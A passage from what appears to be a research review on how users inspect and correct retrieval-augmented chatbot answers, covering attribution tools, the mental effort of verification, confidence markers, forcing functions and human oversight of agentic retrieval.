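Repeated facts seem to be common in retrieved contexts. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined 48 questions about long documents in which a second page repeated the fact needed for the answer. For about half of these questions, the top five search results included both the page that the benchmark marked as correct and a copy of the fact. The researchers chose these questions because copies existed, so this doesn't show how often documents repeat facts. In a separate set of 196 questions, each with 15 candidate passages, at least two passages supported the same fact for 102 of the questions.

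Removing an influential passage can have a limited effect when other passages contain much of the same information. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) gave language models multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity with six passages each, and used several methods to rank the passages by influence. With the best-performing method and a model of 32 billion parameters, the top passage alone recovered 86% of the accuracy that the full context had added. Removing that passage from the full context lost only 25% of the added accuracy, because the other five could supply much of the same information. Ordinary searches may return passages that overlap less, since the researchers included the correct answer in their search queries.

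Repetition is a good reason to let users remove several documents at once, but a weaker reason to let them remove whole topics. A topic model would probably put the two emails and the launch report in the same "spring launch" group, so removing the group would also remove the only document with the right date. The manager needs to remove the passages that contain "5 May", and can find them with a text search and select them with checkboxes. If 30 replies quote the original email, a button that selects every passage with the same claim would save a lot of work. Removing a whole topic makes more sense when none of it fits the question, for example when the manager asks about the past and a folder contains plans for next year.

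### Searching for the documents that decide an answer

*RAGE Against the Machine* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2024) presents RAGE, a tool that automatically searches for documents that change an answer. It can remove documents from the full context until the answer changes, or add documents to an empty context until a chosen answer appears. Either way, it tries single documents first, then pairs, then larger combinations, until it succeeds or reaches a limit. With ten passages, there are ten single removals and 45 pairs to test, so RAGE would need at most 55 tests to find that removing both emails corrects the launch date.

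RAGE can also change the order of the documents, starting with the orders closest to the original. It can't try them all, because ten documents have more than 3.6 million possible orders. RAGE shows the results as a pie chart of the different answers and a table of the combinations or orders that produced them. It also looks for rules, such as that a certain document was present every time the model gave a particular answer.

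In one demonstration, a user asks which of Novak Djokovic, Roger Federer and Rafael Nadal is the best tennis player. The retrieved documents rank the players by different measures, and the model answers "Roger Federer". RAGE finds that every combination of documents that leads to this answer includes a ranking by match wins. That document is first in the context, and moving it to second place changes the answer to Djokovic.

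A single document can also decide a factual answer. When the user asks for the latest winner of the US Open women's championship, only the last document names Coco Gauff, the 2023 champion, and the model answers correctly. Moving that document towards the middle makes the model name Iga Swiatek, the 2022 champion. Here it would be better to remove the older US Open documents individually and keep the newest than to remove the whole group.

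Other answers need several documents. To count how often Djokovic won a player of the year award between 2010 and 2019, the model needed five documents, one for each year he won. Leaving out any of them would probably lower the count, so a leave-one-out test should work well. RAGE tested a sample of document orders, and the count stayed at five.

RAGE checks whether an answer has changed by comparing the text, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and surrounding spaces. This works for short answers like "Roger Federer" but not for a summary of last year's marketing, which the model could word differently every time. For longer answers, the software would have to compare individual claims. RAGE also stops at the first change it finds, so if the model chooses words at random, the answer could change by chance and the search could stop at a combination of documents that had no effect. The demonstrations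 used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, a small model from 2023, and newer models may depend less on document order.

### Following the model's attention

RAGViz (Wang, He and Xiong, 2024) highlights the parts of the retrieved documents that received the most attention while the model wrote its answer. Attention weights are numbers that control how much information the model takes from each earlier word when it produces the next one. When a user drags across any part of the answer to select it, RAGViz colours the words in the documents by their attention weights and shows a total for each document.

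Users can also switch off whole documents or individual words and generate another answer, which appears beside the old one. In the researchers' speed test, which used a small model and answers of at most 100 tokens, each question took about 5.4 seconds from start to finish.

One example is a question about the tallest mountain in the world. With two documents in the context, the model correctly names Mount Everest but adds that Mount McKinley may be taller if measured from its base, at 32,000 feet. With the first document switched off, the answer leaves out this false claim. Another example is a question about what HTML is. The first answer includes details about the syntax of tags, and the highlighting points to a document that discusses tags. Without that document, the answer is shorter and more general. The details about tags were accurate, although Wang and colleagues call them a hallucination,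 and a person learning to write web pages might prefer the first answer. RAGViz users therefore have to decide for themselves whether removing a document improved the answer.

Attention weights alone don't prove that a passage influenced the answer. A weight determines what share of a word's information the model takes, but some words carry much more information than others. For example, a passage with a weight of 0.6 and information of size 1 contributes 0.6, while a passage with a weight of 0.1 and information of size 20 contributes 2. The second passage has the larger effect even though it gets less attention. Information also moves between words as the model processes the prompt, so attention to a word in the launch report may pick up information from an earlier email.

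RAGViz averages attention over all of the model's layers and attention heads, the units that calculate the attention weights. In *Attributing Response to Context*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) traced the use of context to particular heads and to parts of the model that don't calculate attention. An average can blur the contribution of those heads, and it leaves out the other parts. The researchers' method compares the model's word probabilities with and without each sentence of the context, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and increases as they move apart.

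Wang and colleagues suggest using attention scores as a heuristic for diagnosing wrong answers, where concentrated attention on certain documents points to a problem in those documents and scattered attention points to the model's memory. This is a reasonable first guess, but a model can attend closely to a good document and still misread it. RAGE uses attention more cautiously. A user can choose attention or search scores to decide which combinations of documents RAGE tries first, but a document counts as decisive only if changing it changes the answer. An interface for end users could likewise use highlighting to suggest which document to switch off first.

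### Facts the model already knows

Removing documents can also give a misleading result when the model learned the same fact in training. Trinh and colleagues give the example of a question about an old version of the programming library pandas. A retrieved page correctly states that a certain command works in that version, but the model may have learned this in training, so removing the page doesn't change the answer. The page gets a low influence score even though it is the one a user would need to check the answer.

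The researchers trained models further on one collection of cybersecurity texts. They then gave each model contexts with three passages from that collection and three from texts it had not seen in this training. They adapted four methods of measuring influence to guess which passages contained knowledge the model had already learned. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for random guessing. The additional training also changed which passages the methods ranked as most influential. Agreement between the rankings before and after training ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means the rankings are the same.

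*The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) points out that reading an answer doesn't reveal whether the model used a retrieved document, because text written from memory can look the same as text drawn from a matching document. The paper's method looks for differences in the model's internal workings when it runs with and without the context, but users of commercial chatbots can't access those workings.

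A simpler check is to ask the question with no documents. If the answer is the same, the model doesn't need them to produce it. The model may still have used the documents when it had them, but not needing them explains why removing one made no difference. The model could plausibly know the result of a famous tennis match from training, but a private company's launch date is unlikely to be in the training data.

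A low influence score is therefore a poor reason to hide a source. *MegaMem* (2026) shortens its source list after the model has answered, keeping only documents that directly support the answer's claims. This reduced the average list from 5.00 documents to 2.31 without affecting answer quality, because the answers were already written. Users have fewer documents to check, but the list could omit an email that badly influenced the answer. Hiding a source also leaves the answer unchanged until the software removes the source from the context and the model answers again.

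### What carries over from developers' tools

Developers have more powerful tools for the same kind of experiment. *RAG Without the Lag* (Romero Lauro, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) presents raggy, a tool that lets an engineer change the question, passage length, search method or prompt and see how the answer changes. The engineer can also select or deselect passages by hand. These changes are fast because raggy prepares hundreds of versions of the search index in advance, which can take more than an hour. It also saves the program's state at each step, so the engineer can change the passages without rerunning earlier steps.

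Twelve engineers spent 45 minutes each using raggy to improve a chatbot that answered questions about 220 PDFs from a hospital system. Eleven checked the retrieved passages first. One said there was no point working on other parts until the search found the right documents. On average, 71.3% of participants' changes to the search settings would have required slow re-indexing with ordinary tools.

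End users can make a habit of checking retrieval first, but they can't make every repair that engineers can. The engineers most often changed the length of passages, which the manager can't do from a chat window. If a passage breaks off just before the launch date, the manager needs a button that adds the surrounding text. The engineers also liked seeing passages that the search had not selected, and they wanted to open the full documents. Both features would help the manager too.

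The engineers had correct answers to compare with, but they made similar changes for different and sometimes incorrect reasons, and some misunderstood why a change had helped. When the search returned the wrong passages, one engineer blamed the wording of the question and added a step to rewrite it, while another made the passages longer. The rewriting didn't solve the problem, and the first engineer eventually made the passages longer too. A manager who removes an old plan and then gets the right date could similarly blame the plan for an error that disappeared by chance.

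Raggy lets engineers save a correct answer and compare later ones with it. This would be useful for anyone who edits a shared collection. After marking the January budget as outdated, an employee could repeat several saved questions and check that other answers hadn't become worse. But raggy's comparison score measures how similar the two answers' embeddings are, and a sentence with "5 May" may have almost the same embedding as one with "12 May", so someone still has to read the answers to check facts like these.

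Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested *RAGTrace* with four researchers who work on RAG and seven experts from other fields. The tool's main view shows the passages from the original search beside those from a revised search and a reference search, with lines connecting identical passages, so a user can quickly see which useful passages the original search missed. But the reference search uses the correct answer as part of its query. The manager doesn't have that answer, so this comparison mainly suits people who test a chatbot on questions with known answers.

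Each participant chose three questions from a set of 300, looked for problems in the answers of a chatbot that searched Wikipedia, and tried to fix them using RAGTrace. They rated their satisfaction with RAGTrace at 6.18 out of 7 and their own success at 16.73 out of 20. The researchers didn't have anyone else check the improvements, because participants set their own goals and judged relevance differently. The ratings therefore don't show whether the changes made the answers more accurate.

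Participants disagreed about removing documents. One found that, in several tests, removing noisy documents improved the search more than adding context did. Another argued that keeping the collection complete is often more important, and that irrelevant material can be handled through ranking. Both could be right if the first claim applies to the context for a single answer and the second to a shared collection.

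### Why a correction may fail

Suppose the manager removes both emails and the chatbot still answers "5 May". Another copy of the date may remain in the context, perhaps in a calendar entry. The chatbot's earlier answer may also be in the conversation, where the model can read it. The manager can rule out both possibilities by starting a new chat with only the launch report.

If a fact is public, the model may be answering from its training rather than from the retrieved documents. Trinh and colleagues point out that removing a passage doesn't remove what the model has learned. Someone who asks for the current price of a product could delete every outdated price list and still get an old price. Adding a document with the new price is more likely to help, especially if the user tells the model to rely on it, although the model could still give the old one.

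The model can also misread a good document. It might take the date on the report's cover for the date of the launch. In the error analysis by Leung and colleagues, better retrieval barely reduced this kind of mistake. Experts interviewed by Cheng and colleagues before they built RAGTrace also reported that models sometimes misinterpret or ignore retrieved text. The manager could paste the relevant sentence into the question or move the report to the beginning of the context, since position mattered in the tennis examples.

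A correction can also work once and then fail at the next question. Many chatbots search again for each new message, and the emails that matched the first question will probably match a follow-up about the same launch. The software has to exclude rejected documents from every later search in the conversation, including searches the model starts itself in agentic retrieval. If it blocks only the original file, a forwarded copy of the email will get through, but if it blocks everything with a similar embedding, it may also block the launch report, which is about the same event. Blocking exact copies automatically and asking the user about near copies would avoid most of these mistakes, as long as the user can still see which documents are blocked and restore them.

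## Limiting the mental effort of inspection

If the manager has to read ten passages, compare them with the answer, remove two old emails and ask again, using the chatbot may take longer than writing the summary by hand. An interface can make this work easier, or direct the manager's effort to the parts of an answer most likely to be wrong. Less effort isn't always better, though, because users make the least effort when they believe everything the chatbot writes.

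### The steps of a check

To check an answer, the manager has to notice that something might be wrong, find the passage that would settle the matter, read it, compare it with the answer and decide what to change. Making one step easier may leave the others as hard as before. A link that opens the launch report at the right line saves the manager from searching for the passage, but the manager will click it only if something in the answer raised a doubt.

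*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied how people notice doubtful text by having 12 daily users of language models read biographies and explanations of events and scientific topics, all written by a small model. Participants were suspicious of exact dates and names, vague wording, sentences crowded with details, and contradictions. None of these cues would help a manager who gets a clear and consistent summary of the wrong year. Participants were sometimes unsure whether they doubted a statement, or how much of it to mark.

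When users doubted something, their response depended on how much work they expected it to take. They searched the web to check a date because it was quick, and asked the model to explain a vague sentence. When they doubted a whole section, they rarely checked each claim, preferring to have the model rewrite it, compare it with another model's version, or give up on it. They also let some doubts go when the point seemed minor or would take too long to settle.

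### Measuring mental effort

Researchers often measure cognitive load, the mental effort a task requires, with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Hart and Staveland developed in 1988. It covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. According to *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025), the original procedure also weights these six parts for each person, but researchers often use the unweighted "raw" version instead.

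A single average can hide important differences between displays. Suppose one display scores 6 out of 7 for mental demand and 2 for frustration, another scores 3 and 5, and the other ratings are the same. The averages are identical, even though the first display takes more thought and the second is more frustrating. The direction of the performance scale also varies between studies. In *Connecting the Dots* (2026), a score of 1 means perfect performance, while in *TreeReader* (2025) a high score means success. Averaging the second kind of score with the other five ratings without reversing it would count success as workload.

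Time is easier to record but ambiguous, because a check could take five minutes if the text is difficult, the user reads carefully or the page loads slowly. Another method is to give people a second task, such as pressing a key whenever they hear a tone. If they react more slowly while checking an answer, the check is probably taking more of their attention. This measures load as it happens but interferes with the check. The experiments described below used ratings, times and activity logs instead.

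Ratings of mental demand can be only loosely related to performance. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), participants had simple or complex conversations with a chatbot, and the correlation between rated mental demand and recall accuracy was 0.13. The paper treats this as support for the ratings because it was statistically significant, but it accounts for less than 2% of the variation in recall. The correlation was also positive, so participants who remembered more tended to find the task slightly more demanding, perhaps because they tried harder.

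Ease-of-use ratings describe the interface, not the mental effort of inspection. A person can find a button simple to use without doing the reading that inspection requires. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) collected both kinds of rating in *To Trust or to Think*. Participants rated designs that made them pause before seeing or accepting an AI's suggestion as more complex than ordinary designs (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5), but they rated the task as about equally difficult (2.84 and 2.86).

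### When a check is worth making

A simple rule can tell the manager whether to check at all. A check pays when

chance of error × chance of catching it × cost of the error > cost of checking

In an invented example, the answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the manager would catch 60% of errors by checking, and an error that slips through takes 60 minutes to fix. The check saves an average of 0.10 × 0.60 × 60 = 3.6 minutes of rework, so it is worth making if it takes two minutes but not if it takes five. If the answer is going to the board and a mistake would take ten hours to fix, the same check saves an average of 36 minutes.

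The rule leaves out false alarms. If the manager also rejects 5% of correct answers and loses ten minutes each time, that adds an average loss of 0.90 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 minutes and reduces the saving to 3.15 minutes. The rule also ignores who bears each loss. The manager spends time on the check, but the board may bear most of the consequences of a mistake, so a busy manager could reasonably skip a check that the board would want. Some harms, such as a wrong dose of medicine, can't sensibly be measured in minutes.

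People seem to respond to this kind of trade-off. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. Many interfaces are therefore designed to make checking easier. They can also make checking more worthwhile by raising the chance of catching an error or by pointing people to answers that are more likely to be wrong.

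### Showing less at first

Progressive disclosure means showing an overview first and details only when the user asks for them. Suppose the context contains ten passages of 200 words each, and the manager reads 240 words a minute. Reading everything takes more than eight minutes, longer than the 3.6 minutes the check saves. Reading an overview with 20 words per passage, then the full text of two passages, comes to 600 words and takes two and a half minutes.

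This shorter check is worthwhile only if the manager still catches at least 42% of errors, because 0.10 × 0.42 × 60 is about 2.5. If the overview leaves out the dates, the manager may not see that a document is a plan, and the chance of catching the mistake could drop below 42%. The overview therefore has to include whatever would make someone want to open a passage.

*TreeReader* describes a hierarchical reader for research papers. On average, participants reported lower load with it than with an ordinary PDF reader on every NASA-TLX question. Lower load doesn't show that they understood the papers equally well.

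Grouping saves effort by reducing the number of decisions. If six of the ten passages are copies of one email, the manager can judge them together. But the groups have to suit the question. Sorting by subject would put the launch report beside next year's launch plan, while sorting by date would separate finished campaigns from future ones. A group can also hide an exception, such as a forwarded copy with a corrected date. With a label like "six similar emails, two launch dates", the manager would know to look inside.

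AI summaries shorten the reading further, but they add another text that could be wrong. Suppose a summary of ten passages has a 5% chance of dropping the main point of each one, independently of the others. The chance that it drops at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The manager could find the omission only by reading the passages that the summary was meant to replace. A summary is therefore more useful for choosing which passages to open than for deciding to open none. Excerpts from the sources don't reword the evidence, and the people whom Warren and colleagues interviewed tended to prefer them.

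### Confidence and factuality markers

Confidence markers mainly help users notice that a check is needed. *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested coloured underlines with 26 creative professionals, including journalists, documentary filmmakers and story consultants. Each participant spent 20 minutes with each of two chatbot versions, developing story ideas from 162 documents about climate storytelling.

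Both versions quoted the documents and gave numbered citations. One also compared each quote with its source and underlined the quote in green for a strong match, yellow for a partial match or red for a weak one. Clicking a quote opened the source at the quoted line.

| Average per person | Citations only | With coloured quotes |
|---|---|---|
| Hovers on citations and quotes | 3.5 | 21.4 |
| Source documents opened | 1.8 | 2.6 |
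| Trust (1–7) | 4.58 | 5.11 |
| Ease of verification (1–7) | 5.19 | 5.38 |
| Information overload (1–7) | 2.15 | 2.88 |

Only the differences in hovers and trust were statistically significant. The sixfold increase in hovers came from the underlined quotes, which received 525 of the 555 hovers and weren't interactive in the other version. Hovers on the citation numbers fell from 3.5 to about 1.2 per person. Participants made more visits to sources that lasted under 30 seconds (1.3 versus 0.35), so the second version may have encouraged quick looks. That version also had clickable quotes and a 3D map of the documents, so the study can't isolate the effect of the colours.

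Xu and colleagues checked all 84 quotes marked yellow or red by hand and found that 79 were wrong, including 37 that the model had invented. They didn't check the 1,256 green quotes, so the number of errors among those is unknown. A green underline means only that the words match the document, so an accurate quote from the January budget would get one. One participant described answers about hydrogen as misleading, and another complained of outdated sources.

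In their experiment, Warren and colleagues deliberately made some confidence markers misleading by assigning high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right. The markers were a label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a more prominent bubble, or confident or cautious wording beside source icons.

People who saw a high-confidence marker rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those who saw a low-confidence marker rated it at 3.62. Ratings of right and wrong answers differed by about the same amount, so the marker influenced people's judgments about as much as the answer's actual accuracy did, though neither had much effect. After participants learned whether the answer was right, average trust fell more in the high-confidence group (by 0.57 points versus 0.41). Participants only looked at a screenshot and never had to act on it, so we don't know whether the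 markers would have changed their decisions.

The eight people interviewed also disagreed about what confidence means. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that came from the source. One thought that a very confident chatbot must have double-checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. The label "Matches the source text" would be harder to misread than "high confidence".

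U-Lens, the system that Mei and colleagues built after their reading study, also ranks the doubtful parts of an answer. A statistical model estimates the probability that each word, sentence or longer section is supported, using signals that the language model produces as it writes. The priority for checking is 1 minus that probability, so a date with a 30% chance of being supported gets a priority of 0.7 and appears above one with an 80% chance. A card explains what might be wrong and suggests what to do, such as searching for a source.

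Mei and colleagues had 18 people use U-Lens for one answer and, for another, a simpler display that marked each sentence as having low, medium or high support. Participants imagined passing the text to a teammate and could make only five checks on each answer.

| Average result | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Time per check | 3.5 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
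| Checks of text that had no error | 1.75 of 5 | 0.13 of 5 |
| Correct judgments | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Mental demand (1–7) | 5.56 | 3.94 |
| Effort (1–7) | 5.06 | 3.94 |
| Frustration (1–7) | 3.83 | 2.61 |

Every difference in the table was statistically significant except the one in correct judgments. U-Lens saved effort mainly by reducing wasted checks. Assuming people catch 70% of the errors they check for, the rule implies that a U-Lens check is worthwhile only if an error would waste at least about four minutes, compared with about eight minutes for sentence labels. These figures exclude the time people spent reading and choosing what to check. The researchers also picked answers that contained errors, so checks would be worthwhile less often in ordinary use.

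The results warrant caution, partly because the participants were all 18 to 26 years old. The averages for wasted checks can't include all 18 participants, because 18 whole numbers can't average 1.75, so some activity logs may be missing. The researchers also counted how often a check landed on an error, but not how many errors remained in the text.

U-Lens would also miss some of the errors that matter most in retrieval. It checks for unsupported claims and contradictions, but a model may copy a figure from an outdated budget with high confidence. U-Lens also needs access to the model's internal signals, which many commercial chatbots don't provide.

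### Prompts to stop and think

An older approach deliberately adds effort through cognitive forcing functions. These are interruptions, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs in medicine, that make people think before they decide. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested three of them online with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Its suggestion appeared immediately in the ordinary conditions, but in the forcing conditions people had to click to see it, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds.

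When the AI was wrong, people in the forcing conditions accepted its choice of ingredient 48% of the time, compared with 64% in the ordinary conditions. They found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% in the ordinary conditions and 49% for people with no AI. Over all the questions, forcing made almost no difference (57% correct versus 56%). These averages imply that when the AI was right, people were correct about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without, so losses on good suggestions may have offset the gains on bad ones.

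People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. When the AI was wrong, forcing made only those who enjoy effortful thinking significantly better at the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement.

Later evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric judgments of violence risk. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that too much interruption can increase cognitive load and reduce performance. A 30-second delay also slows the user equally on every answer, including the 90% that are right in the invented example.

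In *It makes you think*, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) tried a gentler method they call provocations, which are short AI-written criticisms of an AI's suggestions. The 24 participants, mostly experienced spreadsheet users, used AI-proposed criteria to shortlist charities for a grant or films for a family evening. Half saw a criticism beside each criterion, for example that a detailed proposal doesn't guarantee success.

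The criticisms led some participants to add criteria or notice gaps in the data, but overall scores for reflective thinking and trust didn't differ significantly between the groups. People who saw criticisms were also less likely to report that they had considered whether the AI might be wrong (3.08 versus 4.08 out of 5, p = 0.039). They may have felt that the criticisms had already done this for them. However, the question was one of 14 in that questionnaire. If the questions were independent and the criticisms had no effect, there would be about a 51% chance of at least one result below p = 0.05.

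Participants told Drosos and colleagues that they would pay less attention to provocations if they were in a hurry, and one said that he was used to ignoring "fluff" warnings. A permanent notice that AI can make mistakes would probably go unread for the same reason. A warning such as "All three sources are plans for next year" would give the manager something specific to act on, and the software could show it only when the question is about the past.

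### By default or on request

There is a dispute about whether a chatbot should show the retrieved context by default or only on request. The argument for showing it only on request is that most answers don't need checking and extra text gets in the way. In the reading study by Mei and colleagues, one participant wanted confidence information hidden until he asked for it, and another suggested a small marker that opens the details. Eight of the 18 people who later used U-Lens said its explanations were repetitive or had too much information. Warren and colleagues also recommend putting source information in a dropdown within the answer.

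The argument for showing the context by default is that people must suspect a problem before they ask to see it, and a manager who gets a plausible summary of the wrong year doesn't suspect one. A study by He and Liu found that people hovered over visible sources roughly five times as often as hidden ones, or more.

Buçinca and colleagues' click-to-see condition hid the AI's suggestion until people requested it, which may encourage them to think about the question first. This benefit may not extend to hiding evidence until people request it, because they already have an answer and can simply move on.

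The chatbot could show a one-line summary of the retrieved context by default instead of a full panel. Suppose the manager reads 100 answers a month, and seeing the context would help catch one extra error, saving 60 minutes. Scanning a full panel for a minute per answer would take 100 minutes a month, more than it saves. A line such as "10 passages: 8 plans, 2 emails" takes about three seconds to read, or five minutes a month, so it would save 55 minutes overall if it were enough to reveal the error. The software could open the full panel automatically when passages contradict each other or the subject is medical or legal, where Warren and colleagues suggest that users may need more evidence.

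Any display that marks only some of the text can also make the rest look verified. One U-Lens user said he would never check a sentence that the system hadn't marked, and another admitted to reading the unmarked text less carefully. Six of the 18 users worried that following the markers broke up their reading and weakened their understanding of the whole answer. Others worked harder because they felt they had to look for anything the system had missed.

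Suppose an answer contains 20 claims, four of them wrong, and the software marks three of the wrong ones and one that is right. Of the 16 unmarked claims, one is wrong, or about 6%. Using the earlier figures of a 60% chance of catching an error and 60 minutes lost to an uncaught one, checking an unmarked claim would save an average of 0.0625 × 0.60 × 60 = 2.25 minutes, so a one-minute check would still be worthwhile. A user who assumes that unmarked claims are correct would skip this check.

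Designers can reduce this risk by labeling unchecked text so that it doesn't look like text that passed a check. The label should also name the check. For the January budget, it could read "Quote matches the document; date not checked".

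## Human oversight when software chooses the documents

In December 2025, Glean, which sells a workplace search tool and chatbot, stopped letting chatbot users limit a chat to certain sources, such as Slack or SharePoint, or remove a source from an answer they had already received. Before that, a manager who got a summary of next year's marketing plan could have removed the plan as a source with a few clicks and had the chatbot answer again.

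On 5 November, Glean (2025) announced the change for 2 December. Glean's *Product and feature retirements* and its release notes both give 4 December. The release notes add that customers in a beta programme may have additional controls. Everyone can still filter by source in Glean's ordinary search. They can also add a suggested document to a chat message with a click, but most can't remove a document from the chat that way.

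### Glean's two arguments

Glean wanted a simpler interface and argued that users no longer needed the controls for selecting sources. It said that newer models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave more accurate answers without manual selection, and that users could tell the chatbot in words which sources to use or leave out. One customer asked the company to bring back the removal button, saying that typing an instruction was slower than clicking and could confuse people who weren't used to writing prompts.

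The argument about better models is partly right, because a better model may write better search requests and recognize that the March budget replaced the January one. But the wording of the marketing question doesn't show whether a new employee or the manager wrote it, so even a better model may have to guess or ask. Glean's announcement gives no figures on how often people had used the controls or how accurate the answers were without them.

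A typed request can be more selective than a source filter. "Leave out anything about next year" can exclude the plans and keep the reports, even if both are in the same SharePoint folder. However, the user has to know that the plans are the problem, and the model has to interpret the request correctly and follow it in every search. Software can enforce a ticked box in a source filter without interpretation. It could also combine the two methods by turning the typed request into a visible filter, such as "Excluding 8 plans", which the user can open and correct.

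### How a model chooses its own documents

In October 2025, Glean moved many of its customers to a new agentic engine, which plans its work and adapts as it goes. The change may have made the old controls harder to keep, although the company didn't give this as a reason. When an answer comes from several searches, removing one source from the final list doesn't undo the searches that source led to.

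In agentic retrieval, the model writes a search request, reads the results, and then searches again or answers. Each step adds to a history that the model reads before the next one:

H(t) = H(t−1) + (a(t), I(t))

Here a(t) is the action the model chose at step t, I(t) is the information that came back, and the plus sign means the software appends both to the history. The history begins with the user's question.

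When a search fails, most such systems let the model only reword its request and try again. *Interact-RAG* (Hui, Chen and colleagues, ICLR 2026) presents a system that gives the model more control. The paper illustrates the limits of rewording with a user who asks whether *The Jaws of Death* or *Failure to Launch* came out first. A search for the release date of *The Jaws of Death* may miss a page that calls it "a 1976 thriller film", or return a page about *The Hound of Death*.

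Interact-RAG's model can search by meaning or by exact words and set the weight of each search. It can look for sentences about a particular film or person and change the number of passages it receives. It can also specify documents that later searches must include or leave out, much as people do by hand in Symbiotic RAG. The software merges the search results, applies these choices and returns the highest-ranked passages.

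Hui and colleagues trained the model on about 4,800 examples of searches that had led to correct answers, and then trained it on about 7,000 more questions by scoring its attempts. An attempt scored −1 if the model broke the required format, 0 if it followed the format but answered wrongly, and 1 if it followed the format and answered correctly. The score didn't depend on whether a person could follow the search or would have kept the same documents.

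The evaluation used six sets of questions, four of which require combining several facts. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference answer. Search-R1, an earlier agentic system, is the strongest competitor on average.

| Question set | Single search, 7B model | Search-R1, 7B | Interact-RAG, 7B | Interact-RAG, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (several facts) | 29.8 | 45.2 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
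| 2WikiMultiHopQA (several facts) | 28.0 | 50.9 | 63.6 | 69.6 |
| MuSiQue (several facts) | 9.5 | 25.5 | 30.9 | 34.8 |
| Bamboogle (several facts) | 18.4 | 42.2 | 47.6 | 54.0 |
| Natural Questions (one fact) | 35.1 | 45.3 | 43.7 | 50.9 |
| PopQA (one fact) | 34.6 | 49.3 | 51.6 | 56.0 |
| Average | 25.9 | 43.1 | 47.5 | 52.8 |

In the paper's main comparison, the 8B version of Interact-RAG scored 52.8% and Search-R1 scored 43.1%, but Interact-RAG started from a newer model. With the 7B model, its advantage shrinks from 9.7 to 4.4 percentage points, and Search-R1 does better on Natural Questions. However, Interact-RAG had only about 12,000 training questions, compared with about 170,000 for Search-R1. The test collection was also built around the questions, so searching a company's files could be harder.

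Including and excluding documents contributed little to these results. Hui and colleagues removed those actions, along with the ability to change the number of passages, and tested the 8B version again on three question sets. Its scores fell by 0.8 to 1.2 points, which is four to six questions out of 500 and could easily be chance. Removing all the additional search controls lowered them by 4.7 to 6.2 points. The model excluded and included documents less often as training improved its searches.

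This supports Glean's view that better searching reduces the need to remove documents, at least for questions with one correct answer. It doesn't show how well a model can select documents when only the user knows what the question was for. Better searching also didn't eliminate missing documents. On MuSiQue, the passages the 8B version retrieved contained only about a third of the facts needed for the answers.

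### What disappears from the user's view

An interface can show the manager every passage the model received from a single search, but agentic retrieval changes the context at every step, so a list of the final citations leaves out most of what happened. Suppose the first search for the marketing question returns two plans and the launch report. The model misclassifies the report as a technical document about the product and excludes it. Later searches return more plans, and the answer cites three of them. From those citations, the manager can't tell that the software found the right document and excluded it.

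An excluded document can still affect the answer. In Interact-RAG, an exclusion applies to later searches, but text the model has already read stays in the history.

Exclusions can also lapse, because Hui and colleagues leave it to the model to repeat them when they are still needed. Suppose a user asks the chatbot to ignore an email, and the model repeats the exclusion correctly 95% of the time. The chance that it does so in all of the next six searches is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. In roughly a quarter of such conversations, the email could be retrieved again.

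Xu and colleagues describe filters called retrieval rails, which block or alter passages before the model reads them, for example to hide sensitive information or stop text planted to mislead the model. A full record of the search would therefore list the passages the model read, the documents the search excluded and the documents a filter blocked. If the titles of the blocked documents are confidential, the record should give only the number blocked.

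### Where a person could step in

A person could approve every search, but they would soon tire of it and probably start clicking "approve" without reading. The 7B version of Interact-RAG took an average of 36 seconds to answer a question from 2WikiMultiHopQA, about twice as long as Search-R1. If a question needed four searches and the manager spent 15 seconds approving each one, the approvals would take a minute, which is longer than the average answer took.

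A user can approve the scope of the search with one decision. Before the first search, the manager could choose the marketing folder and last year's dates, and the software could enforce both limits. This would keep out next year's plan, but it could also keep out the launch report if someone had filed it under product development. Limiting the scope works best when the user knows where the documents are, as a lawyer might when a case has its own folder.

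Reviewing the search plan can reveal a misunderstanding before the software starts searching. One version of Interact-RAG starts by writing a plan. To find the birthplace of the director of *Polish-Russian War*, for example, it plans to identify the director and then look up the birthplace. If the plan for the marketing question began with "Find campaigns scheduled for next year", the manager could correct it immediately. But the model's instructions allow it to depart from the plan, so it might run a different search from the one the manager approved. The software could ask for approval again before each departure from the plan.

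Checking the final evidence lets the manager judge what the search returned rather than what it was meant to find. This check comes late, though, and works only if the record lists the documents that were excluded. A line such as "Excluded: spring launch report, judged to be about product design" would give the manager a reason to object.

The software could also ask the user for help when it gets stuck. Xu and colleagues treat human experts as a source that a retrieval system can consult, like a database. If the chatbot found both finished and planned campaigns, it could ask the manager which ones they meant. The answer might help more than several further searches. Hui and colleagues tested no human users, so their experiments can't show which of these interventions would help most.

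### What larger models do for users

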